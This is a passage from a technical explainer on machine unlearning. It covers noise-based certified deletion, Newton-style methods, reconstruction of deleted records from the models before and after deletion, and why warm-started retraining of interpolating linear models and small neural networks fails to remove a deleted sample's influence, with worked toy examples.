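Gradient descent never quite reaches the solution in a finite number of steps, so a trace of the deleted sample remains. As Ullah and colleagues point out, once a sample has taken part in one gradient step, all later steps depend on it. In exact arithmetic, the trace after $k$ warm-started steps is

$$(I-\eta H)^k\,\frac{(X^{\top}X)^{-1}x_i\,e_i}{1-h_i},$$

where $X$ again contains all the data. A small trace is not necessarily hidden. Someone who has the two retained jobs can calculate that the solution is exactly 2. If the firm publishes 2.000868 after ten steps, that person can multiply the excess by $2^{10}$ and recover the original model's excess of 0.889.

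Random noise prevents this. After ten steps, the warm and cold runs in the example are 0.0028 apart. If the firm adds Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 0.014 to either result before publishing it, the two distributions overlap almost completely. In general, when two results differ by a distance $\Delta$ and the noise has standard deviation $\sigma$ in every direction, the guarantee of certified unlearning holds for any $\delta$ with

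$$\varepsilon=\frac{\Delta^2}{2\sigma^2}+\frac{\Delta}{\sigma}\sqrt{2\ln(1/\delta)}.$$

For the firm this gives $\varepsilon\approx1$ at $\delta=10^{-5}$. Ten more steps would reduce $\Delta$, and the noise it requires, by a factor of 1,024.

The firm needs an upper bound on $\Delta$ that holds for every dataset and every permitted deletion. If it set the noise to match the measured $\Delta$, the noise level would reveal something about the deleted job, because $\Delta$ depends on that job.

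Neel and colleagues derived such a bound in *Descent-to-Delete*, and with it the first guarantees that neither the work per deletion nor the error keeps growing over arbitrarily long sequences of deletions. They assume that each sample's loss is $\mu$-strongly convex, with gradient norm at most $G$ and curvature at most $L$. The objective is the average of these losses over $n$ samples, so adding or removing one sample moves the minimiser by at most $2G/(\mu n)$. They double this to $4G/(\mu n)$ because the dataset may shrink to half its original size.

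Suppose the developer takes $I$ gradient steps after every deletion. Each round multiplies the distance to the minimiser by at most $\gamma^I$, so the errors that earlier deletions left behind shrink along with the newest one. If $E$ is the distance before a deletion, the distance afterwards is at most $\gamma^I\left(E+\frac{4G}{\mu n}\right)$. Provided that the original training was long enough, the distance after any number of deletions is therefore at most

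$$\frac{4G}{\mu n}\cdot\frac{\gamma^I}{1-\gamma^I}.$$

A cold start has an error of its own, and Neel and colleagues take double this amount as the bound on $\Delta$. The noise needed for a chosen $\varepsilon$ and $\delta$ is then

$$\sigma=\frac{\Delta}{\sqrt2\left(\sqrt{\ln(1/\delta)+\varepsilon}-\sqrt{\ln(1/\delta)}\right)}.$$

A retrained model would receive the same noise, so the guarantee compares a noisy warm start with a noisy cold start. The noise therefore makes even the first published model less accurate, before anyone has asked for a deletion.

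Retraining to the same accuracy would take about $\ln(\varepsilon n/\sqrt d)$ more steps per deletion, up to a factor that depends on $\gamma$. With a million samples, 100 parameters and $\varepsilon=1$, the logarithm is 11.5. These figures apply when the developer keeps the noise-free parameters secret and starts the next round from them. A developer who starts from the published, noisy parameters doesn't need a secret copy, but each round must also undo the noise added in the previous round, so the minimum number of steps grows with the logarithm of the number of parameters.

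The assumptions fit ridge regression better than plain linear regression. One sample's squared error curves only along $x_i$, so with two or more parameters it is not strongly convex, even if the whole dataset has full column rank. Adding a ridge penalty makes it strongly convex. The gradient of the squared error also grows without limit as the parameters grow, so the bound $G$ exists only if the developer confines the parameters to a bounded region. Allouah and colleagues object that $G$ can then become very large, for example by growing with the number of parameters, and a larger $G$ requires more noise.

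Ullah and colleagues raise a broader objection by comparing *Descent-to-Delete* with their own exact method, which saves intermediate results and retrains only for some deletion requests. They argue that, for the same average unlearning time, *Descent-to-Delete* has the better accuracy guarantee only when $\varepsilon$ and $\delta$ are so large that its unlearning guarantee is very weak.

### Newer results on accuracy and speed

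Allouah and colleagues generalise the noise argument to any optimiser that can get close enough to the minimiser. Their theorem requires a unique minimiser for every dataset that a permitted deletion could leave, but it does not require convexity. They mention principal component analysis and matrix completion as non-convex examples. The usual solutions to these problems are unique only up to a change of sign or a rotation, so a developer would first have to specify which solution to use. Noise methods for neural networks need a different argument because there is no unique minimiser for the optimiser to approach.

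For strongly convex losses, Allouah and colleagues find that training and unlearning both take time proportional to $nd$ times a logarithm. Starting from the original model reduces only the quantity inside the logarithm, as in the cleaning example.

Regehr and colleagues found an error in the part of this analysis that deals with accuracy on new data. The proof treated the gradient of the expected loss on new data as zero at the minimiser of the training loss, but only the training loss is sure to have a zero gradient there. The error does not affect the unlearning guarantee, and Allouah and colleagues have since corrected their proof.

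In the corrected version, the developer deletes up to $m$ of $n$ samples, and someone may choose them with the aim of doing as much damage as possible. Regehr and colleagues assume that the parameters lie in a bounded region, that the best parameters for new data have zero gradient, and that each sample's loss satisfies the same three conditions as in *Descent-to-Delete*. The expected loss on new data then exceeds the lowest possible value by at most a constant times

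$$\frac{L}{\mu}\cdot\frac{G^2}{\mu}\left(\frac1n+\frac{m^2}{n^2}\right)+\frac{L}{\mu}\,r+L\,s^2,$$

where $r$ is how far the retained loss still is from its minimum and $s^2$ is the expected squared length of the noise. The first term is also their bound for retraining from scratch. With a million samples, the $1/n$ part dominates until the developer deletes about 1,000 of them. Deleting 10,000 makes the $m^2/n^2$ part a hundred times larger than the $1/n$ part.

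A warm start therefore has the same accuracy guarantee as retraining if the developer runs it for long enough and keeps the noise small. Its only advantage is the logarithmic saving in time, which is a modest gain for giving up exactness. For a small regression, the direct solution is better.

Doikov and Koloskova (2026), in *On Optimization Complexity of Second-Order Certified Unlearning*, reduce the number of steps with a version of *Newton's method*, which uses the curvature of the loss as well as its gradient. They begin with a bound on how far the solution moves. For a squared penalty with weight $\mu$,

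$$\|w_{\text{old}}-w^*\|\le\frac{\rho}{\mu}\,\pi(w^*),$$

where $\rho$ is the deleted share of the data and $\pi(w)$ is the length of the gradient of the deleted data's loss plus the penalty at $w$. If the retrained model predicts the deleted samples well, $\pi(w^*)$ is usually small and the original model is already close. The leave-one-out formula has the same property, since its correction is proportional to the retrained model's error on the deleted sample.

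Their main results cover linear models whose loss satisfies $|\ell'''(t)|\le M\,\ell''(t)$, a condition that limits how quickly the curvature can change. $M$ is 0 for squared error and 1 for logistic loss. They also assume that the original model is the exact minimiser on all the data, although they say that this can be relaxed. To come within a distance $\tau$ of the new solution, their method needs on the order of

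$$M\sqrt{\frac{\rho\,\pi(w_{\text{old}})}{\mu}}+\ln\frac{\rho\,\pi(w_{\text{old}})}{\mu\tau}$$

steps. Gradient descent needs a similar logarithm multiplied by the ratio of the largest curvature to $\mu$, which can be in the thousands for badly scaled data. Each Newton step costs more, however, because it involves a matrix with a row and a column for every parameter.

The method then adds Gaussian noise with covariance $\sigma^2B^{-1}$, where $B$ is the retained data's $X^{\top}X$. This puts less noise in the directions that the retained data determine most precisely. Measuring distances with the same matrix $B$, they set

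$$\sigma=\frac{\tau}{\varepsilon}\max\left\{1,\,2\sqrt{2\ln(2/\delta)}\right\}$$

for $\varepsilon$ between 0 and 1. At $\delta=10^{-5}$, this is about ten times $\tau/\varepsilon$. The choice of $B$ requires the retained data to have full column rank, since $B$ otherwise has no inverse.

For linear and ridge regression, a single Newton step reaches the retained solution. In the cleaning example, the step from the original model subtracts the gradient divided by the curvature, $(5\times\frac89)/5=\frac89$, and ends at 2. This step is the leave-one-out formula in another form. Doikov and Koloskova's method therefore helps mainly with logistic regression and similar models, where the curvature changes with the parameters and one step is not enough.

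### What the old and new models reveal together

Even after exact unlearning, comparing the old and new models can reveal the deleted sample, just as the two sums gave away Alice's number. Multiplying the leave-one-out formula by $X^{\top}X$ gives

$$X^{\top}X\,(b-b_{(i)})=\left(y_i-x_i^{\top}b_{(i)}\right)x_i.$$

The right-hand side is the deleted sample's feature vector multiplied by a single unknown number. If the model has an intercept, one of the features is always 1, so the matching entry of the right-hand side equals that number. Dividing the right-hand side by this entry recovers the features.

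In the cleaning firm's model with an intercept, the original solution on all three jobs is an intercept of $-2$ and a rate of 4. After the deletion it is an intercept of 0 and a rate of 2. The difference is $(-2,\,2)$, and

$$\begin{pmatrix}3&5\\5&9\end{pmatrix}\begin{pmatrix}-2\\2\end{pmatrix}=\begin{pmatrix}4\\8\end{pmatrix}.$$

Dividing by the first entry gives $(1,\,2)$, so the deleted job had two rooms. The first entry, 4, is also the new model's error on that job. The new model predicts 4 hours for two rooms, so the job took $4+4=8$ hours. Anyone who has both models and this matrix can recover the complete record.

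An outsider would not normally know $X^{\top}X$, but Bertran, Tang and colleagues (2024), in *Reconstruction Attacks on Machine Unlearning*, estimate it from public samples of the same population. Their attacker has the parameters from before and after the deletion but none of the training data. They trained ridge regressions to predict income from American census survey data for three states, then fully retrained each model without one person, for every person in the training set. The attack reconstructed the deleted person's features almost perfectly. The original models explained only 28 to 31% of the variation in income, and a leading attack on a single model did little better than chance at telling whether a given person was in the training data. The leak therefore comes from having both models, and more precise unlearning does not prevent it.

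The published derivation mistakenly divides the right-hand side by $1+x_i^{\top}(X^{\top}X)^{-1}x_i$, which is correct only if $X$ excludes the deleted row. This error changes the scale of the right-hand side but not its direction, so the attack still works after the division by the intercept's entry.

For logistic regression, the relation and the reconstructions are only approximate, although many of the reconstructions are still close. Bertran and colleagues also recover recognisable photographs from a linear classifier trained on 4,096 fixed random features of each image.

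The attack fails if the new model already predicts the deleted sample perfectly. Bertran and colleagues note that the difference between the two models is then zero. Deleting several samples at once also makes the attack harder, because the right-hand side becomes a sum with one term per deleted sample. This does not guarantee protection, since one unusual sample may dominate the sum.

Bertran and colleagues recommend differential privacy. *Descent-to-Delete* already provides some, because the developer adds fresh noise to each published model. Neel and colleagues show that the models published before and after a deletion are together $(2\varepsilon,2\delta)$-differentially private, which limits what anyone can infer about the deleted person from the pair. Guo and colleagues' method lacks this property because it adds randomness during training but not at deletion. The protection in *Descent-to-Delete*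 depends on keeping the noise-free parameters secret, because an attacker who had those from before and after the deletion could make the same calculation.

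## Linear models with more parameters than samples

A warm start can fail even without a neural network, as it did with the cleaning firm's richer model. For any linear model with more parameters than retained samples and no regularisation penalty, we can use algebra to calculate exactly which part of the parameters retraining cannot change.

### Gradient descent ends at the nearest solution

Let $x_i$ be the retained inputs, which form the rows of $X$, and let $y_i$ be their labels. The gradient of the squared error $\tfrac12\|Xw-y\|^2$ is

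$$X^{\top}(Xw-y)=\sum_i\left(x_i^{\top}w-y_i\right)x_i.$$

Each gradient is a sum of the retained inputs, each weighted by the model's error on that sample. Gradient descent from a start $w_0$ can therefore change the parameters only by a vector in the *span* of the retained inputs, which is the set of all their weighted sums. An unconstrained direction is perpendicular to every retained input, so gradient descent never changes the parameters' component along it.

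Oymak and Soltanolkotabi (2018), in *Overparameterized Nonlinear Learning*, use this fact to work out where gradient descent ends. Suppose that the retained inputs are linearly independent, so that some parameters fit every label. With a small enough step size, the errors on the retained data shrink geometrically to zero, and gradient descent converges to an interpolating solution $\hat w$. Let $u$ be any other interpolating solution. Both fit the retained data, so $X(u-\hat w)=0$, which makes $u-\hat w$ an unconstrained direction. The path from $w_0$ to $\hat w$ lies in the span and is perpendicular to it. By Pythagoras's theorem,

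$$\|u-w_0\|^2=\|\hat w-w_0\|^2+\|u-\hat w\|^2,$$

so $\hat w$ is the interpolating solution nearest to the start. Written out, it is

$$\hat w=(I-P_r)\,w_0+X^{\top}(XX^{\top})^{-1}y,\qquad P_r=X^{\top}(XX^{\top})^{-1}X,$$

where $P_r$ projects a vector onto the span of the retained inputs. The first term is the part of the start that training cannot change. The second term depends only on the retained data and is the minimum-norm solution, the interpolating solution with the smallest parameter vector.

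Gradient descent does not change the part of the starting weights that is orthogonal to the training inputs. If the weights start at zero, that part is zero, so training leads to the minimum-norm solution, as *Fit without fear* (2021) explains. *Predictive Model Degrees of Freedom in Linear Regression* (2021) points out that varying the starting weights produces every interpolating solution.

Now suppose the original model $w_0$ fits all of its training data exactly. It then also fits the retained data, so the interpolating solution nearest to $w_0$ is $w_0$ itself, and warm-started retraining leaves the model unchanged.

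Changing the optimiser does not help. Stochastic gradient descent, which uses one sample or a small batch per step, also moves within the span, and *Stochastic Gradient/Mirror Descent* (2018) proves that it converges to the interpolating solution nearest to its start. AdaGrad's separate step sizes for each parameter can take a cold start out of the span and to a different solution, but a warm start stays at the original model because every retained sample's gradient is zero there.

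### An example with two parameters

Suppose the cleaning firm has records of only two jobs, both with one room. The job without an oven took 1 hour and the job with an oven took 3. The model's parameters are $w_1$, the hours per room, and $w_2$, the extra hours for an oven, so the inputs are $(1,0)$ with label 1 and $(1,1)$ with label 3. These two samples determine both parameters, so the original model is $(1,2)$ regardless of where training started. The client with the oven then asks the firm to delete their record.

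The gradient on the retained job is $(w_1-1,\;0)$. It is zero at $(1,2)$, so the warm start stays there and still predicts 3 hours for the deleted job. A cold start from $(0,0)$ moves along the first axis to $(1,0)$ and predicts 1 hour for that job.

If the original training had stopped slightly early, for instance at $(1.1,\,1.8)$, the gradient would not be zero and retraining would appear to have an effect, but it would only correct the first coordinate to 1 and leave the second at 1.8.

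A cold start from $(a,b)$ ends at $(1,b)$, so it also keeps part of its starting point, and both kinds of retraining produce a model with an arbitrary $w_2$. In the cold start, $b$ comes from an initialisation that does not depend on the deleted data, which is all that exact unlearning requires. The warm start's value of 2 comes from the deleted label, because $2=3-1$.

If $b$ is random with mean 0 and standard deviation 0.1, cold-started models predict about $1\pm0.1$ hours for the deleted job, so the warm-started prediction of 3 hours is 20 standard deviations away. A cold start that happened to draw $b=2$ would legitimately end at the same parameters as the warm start, but the warm start fails because it ends there every time.

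### How large the remaining influence is

The same reasoning gives the warm-start gap for any single deletion from an interpolating model. Let $x_f$ and $y_f$ be the deleted input and label, and let $x_\perp$ be the part of $x_f$ that is perpendicular to all the retained inputs. Suppose that $x_\perp$ is not zero, and compare the warm start with a cold start from the initialisation that the original training used. The two models agree on the retained data, and they agree in every direction that no training input touches. They can therefore differ only along $x_\perp$. The warm-started model fits the deleted label exactly, which fixes the distance:

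$$w_{\text{warm}}-w_{\text{cold}}=\frac{y_f-x_f^{\top}w_{\text{cold}}}{\|x_\perp\|^2}\;x_\perp.$$

The numerator is the cold-started model's error on the deleted sample. In the oven example, this error is 2 and $x_\perp=(0,1)$, so the gap is $(0,2)$. If the cold-started model had predicted the deleted label correctly, there would be no gap.

The length of the gap is this error divided by $\|x_\perp\|$. A deleted sample that closely resembles the retained ones can therefore leave a larger gap than an unusual one. If the deleted input had been $(1,\,0.1)$ with the same label of 3, the original model would have needed $w_2=20$ to fit it. The warm start would keep this value and predict 21 hours for an input of $(1,1)$, while a cold start from zero would predict 1 hour.

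This trace always shows up in the model's predictions for the deleted data. The gap between the warm-started and cold-started models lies entirely within the span of the retained and deleted inputs, so if the two models predict the same values for all of those inputs, the gap is zero. A non-zero gap therefore means that the cold-started model gets at least one deleted label wrong, while the warm-started model still gets all of them right.

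### Ding and colleagues' theorems

*Understanding Fine-tuning in Approximate Unlearning* (Ding, Sharma and colleagues, 2024) analyses the linear case to explain why an image classifier can still recognise most pictures of a class it was supposed to forget after *fine-tuning*, the paper's term for a warm start. The analysis assumes that one true parameter vector $w_*$ generates every label without noise and that there are far more features than samples. The original model $w_o$ is the minimum-norm solution on all the data. The fine-tuned model $w_t$ is the solution nearest to $w_o$ that fits a chosen part of the retained data, and the reference is the minimum-norm solution on all the retained data.

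Their formula for the fine-tuned model is

$$w_t=(I-P_t)\,w_o+P_t\,w_*^{r},$$

where $P_t$ projects onto the span of the inputs used for fine-tuning and $w_*^{r}$ is the part of $w_*$ that belongs to the retained data's features. Fine-tuning replaces the original model's component in that span with the true one. But the original model already fits those samples, so the replacement equals what was there before, and $w_t=w_o$.

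The first theorem covers *distinct features*, meaning that no feature is non-zero in both the retained and the deleted data. The fine-tuned model then has zero loss on both sets. The reference model has zero loss on the retained data, but on the deleted data its loss is

$$\frac{1}{n_f}\,\|X_f\,w_*^{f}\|^2,$$

where $X_f$ holds the $n_f$ deleted inputs and $w_*^{f}$ is the part of $w_*$ that belongs to their features. This is the average of the squared deleted labels. Training from zero on the retained data never moves the weights of features that occur only in the deleted data, so the reference model predicts zero for every deleted sample.

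The second theorem allows some features to overlap. With $w_*^{\text{lap}}$ for the shared part of $w_*$, and $w_*^{r}$ and $w_*^{f}$ now covering only the unshared features, the fine-tuned model again has zero loss on both sets. The reference model's loss on the deleted data becomes

$$\frac{1}{n_f}\left\|X_f\left[P_r\left(w_*^{r}+w_*^{\text{lap}}\right)-\left(w_*^{f}+w_*^{\text{lap}}\right)\right]\right\|^2.$$

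The oven example is of this kind because both jobs have a room and only the deleted one has an oven. In this example, $w_*^{\text{lap}}=(1,0)$, $w_*^{f}=(0,2)$ and $w_*^{r}$ is zero. The expression in square brackets is $(0,-2)$, and the loss is 4, the square of the 2-hour error.

The assumptions about features are needed only to calculate the reference model's loss. The result for the fine-tuned model holds for any features, with or without label noise, as long as the original model fits every sample. This is why Ding and colleagues find that the number of overlapping features makes no difference to the fine-tuned model.

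Experiments test the theorems on synthetic data with 40 features and 40 samples, 10 of which are deleted. The labels have no noise, and the retained and deleted data share either no features or eight. Fine-tuning uses between 1 and 29 of the 30 retained samples. For every number of samples, the fine-tuned model has zero loss on both the retained and the deleted data, while the reference model has nonzero loss on the deleted data.

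The check confirms the algebra but does not test an optimiser, because Ding and colleagues calculate the models from the equations instead of training them. It also uses as many samples as features, although the theory assumes far fewer samples. In the version without overlap, the 30 retained samples use only 20 features, so they cannot be linearly independent and the inverse in the paper's projection formula does not exist. Replacing it with a pseudoinverse, which handles dependent inputs, fixes the formula and leaves the conclusion unchanged. Fine-tuning still fails in this setup because the retained samples contain no information about the other 20 features. This strengthens the case in one respect, since the retained samples outnumber the features they use.

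Moving away from the original model therefore requires a different objective. One option is to add updates that raise the loss on the deleted data. *Why Some Models Resist Unlearning* (2026) examines whether such updates escape the original minimum or stay close to it, in which case unlearning fails. Another option is to add a ridge penalty, which changes the objective without using the deleted data.

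### A small ridge penalty works, but slowly

Suppose the firm had used a ridge penalty from the beginning, with $\lambda=0.01$, and minimised half the sum of squared errors plus $\frac{\lambda}{2}\|w\|^2$. The original model is then about $(1.010,\,1.971)$. After the deletion the objective is

$$\tfrac12(w_1-1)^2+\tfrac{\lambda}{2}\left(w_1^2+w_2^2\right),$$

which has a unique minimiser at $w_1=1/1.01\approx0.990$ and $w_2=0$. Warm and cold starts both converge to it, so the warm start gives exact unlearning in the limit.

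The parameter $w_1$ approaches that limit much faster than $w_2$ does. With step size $\eta$, each step multiplies the error in $w_1$ by $1-\eta(1+\lambda)$ and multiplies $w_2$ by $1-\eta\lambda$. For $\eta=0.1$, these factors are 0.899 and 0.999.

| Steps | $w_1$ | $w_2$ | Predicted hours for the deleted job |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.010 | 1.971 | 2.98 |
| 50 | 0.990 | 1.875 | 2.86 |
| 693 | 0.990 | 0.985 | 1.98 |
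| 2,000 | 0.990 | 0.266 | 1.26 |
| 5,281 | 0.990 | 0.010 | 1.00 |

After 50 steps $w_1$ has settled, but $w_2$ has lost only 5% of its value. $w_2$ halves about every 693 steps and takes about 5,300 steps to fall from 1.97 to 0.01. A cold start from zero keeps $w_2$ at 0 throughout and brings $w_1$ to within 0.0001 of its limit in 87 steps.

The loss on the retained job does not reveal the problem, because half the job's squared error is below 0.00005 at every step of the warm start, including the first. The stopping rule for ridge regression does reveal it. The rule divides the length of the gradient by the smallest eigenvalue, which is $\lambda$ here, so a gradient of length 0.028 at the start means that the solution may be as far as 2.8 away.

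A smaller penalty slows convergence proportionally. With $\lambda=10^{-6}$ and the same step size, $w_2$ takes about 6.9 million steps to halve. As $\lambda$ approaches zero, the unique minimiser approaches the minimum-norm solution $(1,0)$, but the time needed to reach it grows without limit. With no penalty, training stays at the warm start, $(1,2)$.

Xu, Vardi and Safran (2026), in *To Grok Grokking*, study the same slow direction in models trained from a random start. *Grokking* is an improvement on new data that comes long after a model has fitted its training data. In their simplest case, every true label is zero and the model has $m$ parameters and $n$ samples, with $m$ well above $n$. After $t$ steps, the training loss is at most a constant times

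$$\left(1-\frac{\eta\,\lambda_{\min}^{+}}{n}-\eta\lambda\right)^{2t},$$

where $\lambda_{\min}^{+}$ is the smallest non-zero eigenvalue of $X^{\top}X$. With high probability, the loss on new data is at least another constant times $(1-\eta\lambda)^{2t}$, provided that new inputs vary in every direction. The model therefore fits its training data at a speed that hardly depends on a small $\lambda$, while good predictions on new data take time proportional to $1/\lambda$. Their experiments with 100 samples and 1,000 features follow this scaling closely.

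The random initialisation lingers in those models. In a warm start, the same slow direction holds the deleted sample's contribution, so a developer should expect that to fade just as slowly. After 1,000 steps in the oven example, a cold start from a random point still has 37% of its initial $b$ and the warm start still has 37% of 1.97, so the two runs do not match even if they stop at the same time.

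Momentum, which adds a fraction $\beta$ of the previous step to the current one, can shorten the wait. Kim (2026), in *Grokking on the Weight-Decay Clock*, solves this case exactly for linear models and finds that the number of steps is roughly proportional to

$$\frac{1-\beta}{\eta\lambda}$$

when the penalty is weak. With $\beta=0.9$, the oven example needs about 480 steps instead of 5,281. This speed-up depends on how the optimiser applies the penalty. If the penalty's gradient passes through the momentum term, successive steps build on each other. With *decoupled weight decay*, the optimiser instead shrinks the parameters directly at each step. The loss has no gradient along an unconstrained direction, so momentum has nothing to build up there and the full 5,281 steps remain necessary.

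A larger step size also helps. The best fixed step size for plain gradient descent in this example is about 1.96, which reduces the number of steps to 267. Where it is feasible, solving the linear equations directly needs no gradient steps.

### A well-fitted sample can still have a large influence

With a ridge penalty, the original model predicts 2.98 hours for the job that took 3, an error of 0.02. The model retrained without that job predicts 0.99 hours, so a small error on a job does not mean that deleting it would change little.

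Zhao, Mohammadi Amiri and Magdon-Ismail (2026), in *Loss is Not Behavior*, derive a version of the leave-one-out formula that accounts for the difference. Let $H=X^{\top}X+\lambda I$ be the matrix for the retained data and $w_o$ the original ridge solution. For any input $x_a$, retraining changes the prediction by

$$x_a^{\top}H^{-1}x_f\left(x_f^{\top}w_o-y_f\right).$$

The term in brackets is the original model's error on the deleted sample. The factor in front of it measures how strongly a change that concerns the deleted input carries over to $x_a$. When $x_a$ is the deleted input itself, Zhao and colleagues call this factor the sample's self-leverage, and it is large if the retained data say little about that input. For the oven job it is

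$$\frac{1}{1.01}+\frac{1}{0.01}\approx101.$$

Multiplying the leverage by the error of $-0.0197$ gives a change of $-1.99$ hours. The second fraction is $1/\lambda$ because only the penalty acts on $w_2$ after the deletion. A weaker penalty makes the original error smaller and the leverage larger, and their product approaches $-2$.

The developer can calculate this change before retraining, and a large value suggests that a short warm start will not be enough. In their image-classification experiments with neural networks, Zhao and colleagues use a warm-started model as the retrained reference. Any influence of the deleted data that remains after the warm start is therefore also present in the reference, so those experiments cannot reveal it.

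### Many solutions cause the failure

The number of parameters does not determine whether a warm start works. Ridge regression has a unique minimiser with any number of parameters. Without a penalty, the oven model would keep $w_2=2$ even if the firm retained 1,000 identical jobs without an oven.

Warm-starting can still give exact unlearning when many solutions fit the remaining data, if the deleted sample did not affect which solution training reached. Suppose a model with three parameters is trained on two samples, $(1,0,0)$ with label 1 and $(2,0,0)$ with label 2, and the developer deletes the second. Training from a random start $(a,b,c)$ gave the original model $(1,b,c)$, and the warm start stays there. A cold start ends at $(1,b',c')$, with $b'$ and $c'$ drawn from the same distribution as $b$ and $c$. Both procedures therefore produce the same distribution over parameters, so unlearning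 is exact for this deletion.

For least squares without a penalty, whether a warm start unlearns exactly depends on whether the deleted inputs lie in the span of the retained ones. If they do, the deletion changes neither the rank of $X$ nor the unconstrained directions, so everything that a warm start preserves comes from the original initialisation. Otherwise, the deletion frees at least one direction in which the deleted labels had helped to set the parameters, and a warm start preserves their influence there.

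Over-parameterisation makes this second outcome the usual one. When the features have a continuous joint distribution and there are at least as many parameters as samples, the inputs are linearly independent with probability one. No input then lies in the span of the others, so every deletion leaves one more direction in parameter space that the remaining data do not constrain.

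## Why a multilayer perceptron with zero training loss keeps the old solution

In a linear model, each retained sample contributes its error times its input to the gradient. In a multilayer perceptron (MLP), it contributes its error times the gradient of the network's output with respect to the weights. If the network fits every sample exactly, all the errors are zero, so the gradient on the retained data is also zero and warm-started retraining doesn't change the weights.

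### Zero errors give a zero gradient

Let $f(\theta,x)$ be the network's output for input $x$ when its parameters are $\theta$. If the loss is half the sum of squared errors,

$$L(\theta)=\tfrac12\sum_i r_i^2,\qquad r_i=f(\theta,x_i)-y_i,$$

the chain rule gives

$$\nabla L(\theta)=\sum_i r_i\,\nabla_\theta f(\theta,x_i).$$

The error $r_i$ is the *residual* of sample $i$. The vector $\nabla_\theta f(\theta,x_i)$ is its *output gradient*, which measures how the output for $x_i$ responds to a small change in each parameter. In a linear model, the output gradient is $x_i$.

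At an interpolating solution, every residual is zero, so every term of the gradient sum is zero. The gradient is therefore zero on the full training set and on any subset of it, including the retained data, regardless of the network's depth.

When a model does not fit its data exactly, the examples' gradients at the minimum sum to zero, but are not all zero individually. The cleaning firm's one-parameter model had its minimum at $w=2.5$ because the three jobs contributed $0.5$, $4$ and $-4.5$ to the gradient. Deleting the third job left a gradient of $4.5$, so retraining moved the parameter. In an interpolating network, each example's gradient is already zero, so the total stays at zero after a deletion and retraining leaves the weights where they were.

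As with linear models, changing the optimiser does not help. An optimiser that resumes with momentum from the original training may move the weights slightly, but that momentum comes partly from the deleted data.

The curvature shows how much freedom the retained data leave. Where the network is smooth, the matrix of second derivatives at an interpolating solution is

$$\sum_i \nabla_\theta f(\theta,x_i)\,\nabla_\theta f(\theta,x_i)^{\top},$$

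whose rank cannot exceed the number of retained samples. A network with 10,000 parameters and 1,000 retained samples has at least 9,000 directions in which the loss has no curvature. These are the network's counterpart of the unconstrained directions in a linear model, although they change as the parameters move.

### Block and colleagues' theorem

Block and colleagues extend this argument to a broad class of unlearning methods. They consider any update of the form

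$$\theta_{\text{new}}=\theta^*-P_r\,\nabla J(\theta^*;D_r)+P_f\,\nabla J(\theta^*;D_f)+\xi,$$

where $\theta^*$ is the original model, $J$ is the average loss, and $D_r$ and $D_f$ are the retained and deleted data. $P_r$ and $P_f$ are positive semi-definite matrices, which can rescale a gradient but never reverse it, and $\xi$ is random noise with mean zero.

A warm-started gradient step has this form, with a step size in place of $P_r$ and no other terms. The term with $P_f$ covers both gradient ascent, which raises the loss on the deleted data, and influence functions, which use the curvature of the loss to estimate the effect of removing a sample.

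Their Theorem 2.1 makes two assumptions: the original model fits every sample exactly, and each sample's loss is lowest when the output equals the label. The update then returns

$$\theta_{\text{new}}=\theta^*+\xi.$$

The original model minimises the loss on each individual sample, so the gradient of each sample's loss is zero. This includes the deleted samples, so even gradient ascent on their loss would leave the model unchanged.

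Adding noise does not solve the problem because the noise is centred on the original model. In ridge regression, the noise only has to hide the small distance to the retrained model that remains after the gradient steps, but in an interpolating network it would have to hide the whole warm-start gap.

The theorem covers a single update. Without noise, it extends to any number of steps because every step starts from $\theta^*$ again. With noise, the second step starts from a network with non-zero residuals, so the gradients are no longer zero. Descent on the retained data then mostly undoes the noise's effect on the retained predictions, while ascent on the deleted data amplifies any small error the noise created there. Block and colleagues therefore go further than their theorem when they describe loss-gradient methods as ineffective, and in their own experiments repeated gradient ascent does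 change the networks.

### Choosing among networks that fit the retained data

The unchanged network minimises the retained loss, but Block and colleagues do not count it as unlearned because it can reveal information about the deleted data. In an appendix, they illustrate this with a linear model that has more features than samples. If training starts from zero, the original model's weights lie in the span of all the inputs, while the weights of a model trained only on the retained data would lie in the smaller span of the retained inputs. Someone who has the retained inputs can therefore subtract the part of the original weights that lies in their span, leaving a remainder that comes from the deleted inputs.

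In the two-job oven example, the original model was $(1,2)$ and the retained input was $(1,0)$. The remainder, $(0,2)$, shows that the deleted job included an oven. Block and colleagues write that the original model necessarily leaks information in this way. The exception is when the cold-started model predicts the deleted label correctly, because the remainder is the warm-start gap, which is then zero.

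To choose among the minimisers, they define the target as

$$\theta_r^*\in\operatorname*{argmin}_{\theta} R(\theta)\quad\text{subject to}\quad \theta\in\operatorname*{argmin}_{\theta'}J(\theta';D_r),$$

where $R$ measures the model's complexity. If only one minimiser has the lowest complexity, this target depends on the retained data alone. For a linear model with $R(\theta)=\|\theta\|$, it is the minimum-norm solution.

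The definition gives a less clear target for MLPs. For networks with one hidden layer, Block and colleagues let $R$ count the active hidden units. Swapping two hidden units changes the parameter vector but neither the function nor the count, so the target is not unique, and the smallest possible number of units is generally unknown. Ordinary training from a random start is also not designed to find the narrowest network. A network can therefore meet this definition without matching what a cold start would produce, which exact unlearning requires.

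### A network with two hidden units

The following network is small enough to check by hand:

$$f(x)=\operatorname{relu}(x)+4\operatorname{relu}(x-1.5).$$

The function $\operatorname{relu}(z)$ equals $z$ when $z$ is positive and 0 otherwise. A and B are the two hidden units, in the order they appear in the formula. The retained samples are $(0,0)$ and $(1,1)$, and the deleted sample is $(2,4)$.

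| Sample | Output of A | Input to B, $x-1.5$ | Output of B | $f(x)$ | Label |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Retained, $x=0$ | 0 | −1.5 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Retained, $x=1$ | 1 | −0.5 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Deleted, $x=2$ | 2 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 4 | 4 |

The network fits all three samples, so the gradient of the loss on the two retained samples is zero and retraining from a warm start leaves the weights unchanged. The network still outputs 4 at $x=2$ after any number of steps. Unit A alone, $\operatorname{relu}(x)$, also fits both retained samples, but it outputs 2 at $x=2$.

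Unit B exists only because of the deleted sample. Its output weight had to satisfy $2+0.5a=4$, which gives $a=4$. To see how retraining could change it, write the unit as $a\operatorname{relu}(wx+b)$ with $a=4$, $w=1$ and $b=-1.5$. Its part of the output gradient is

$$\frac{\partial f}{\partial a}=\operatorname{relu}(wx+b),\qquad \frac{\partial f}{\partial w}=a\,x,\qquad \frac{\partial f}{\partial b}=a,$$

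where the last two hold only if $wx+b>0$ and are zero otherwise. At $x=2$ the three values are 0.5, 8 and 4. At both retained samples the unit is off and all three are zero.

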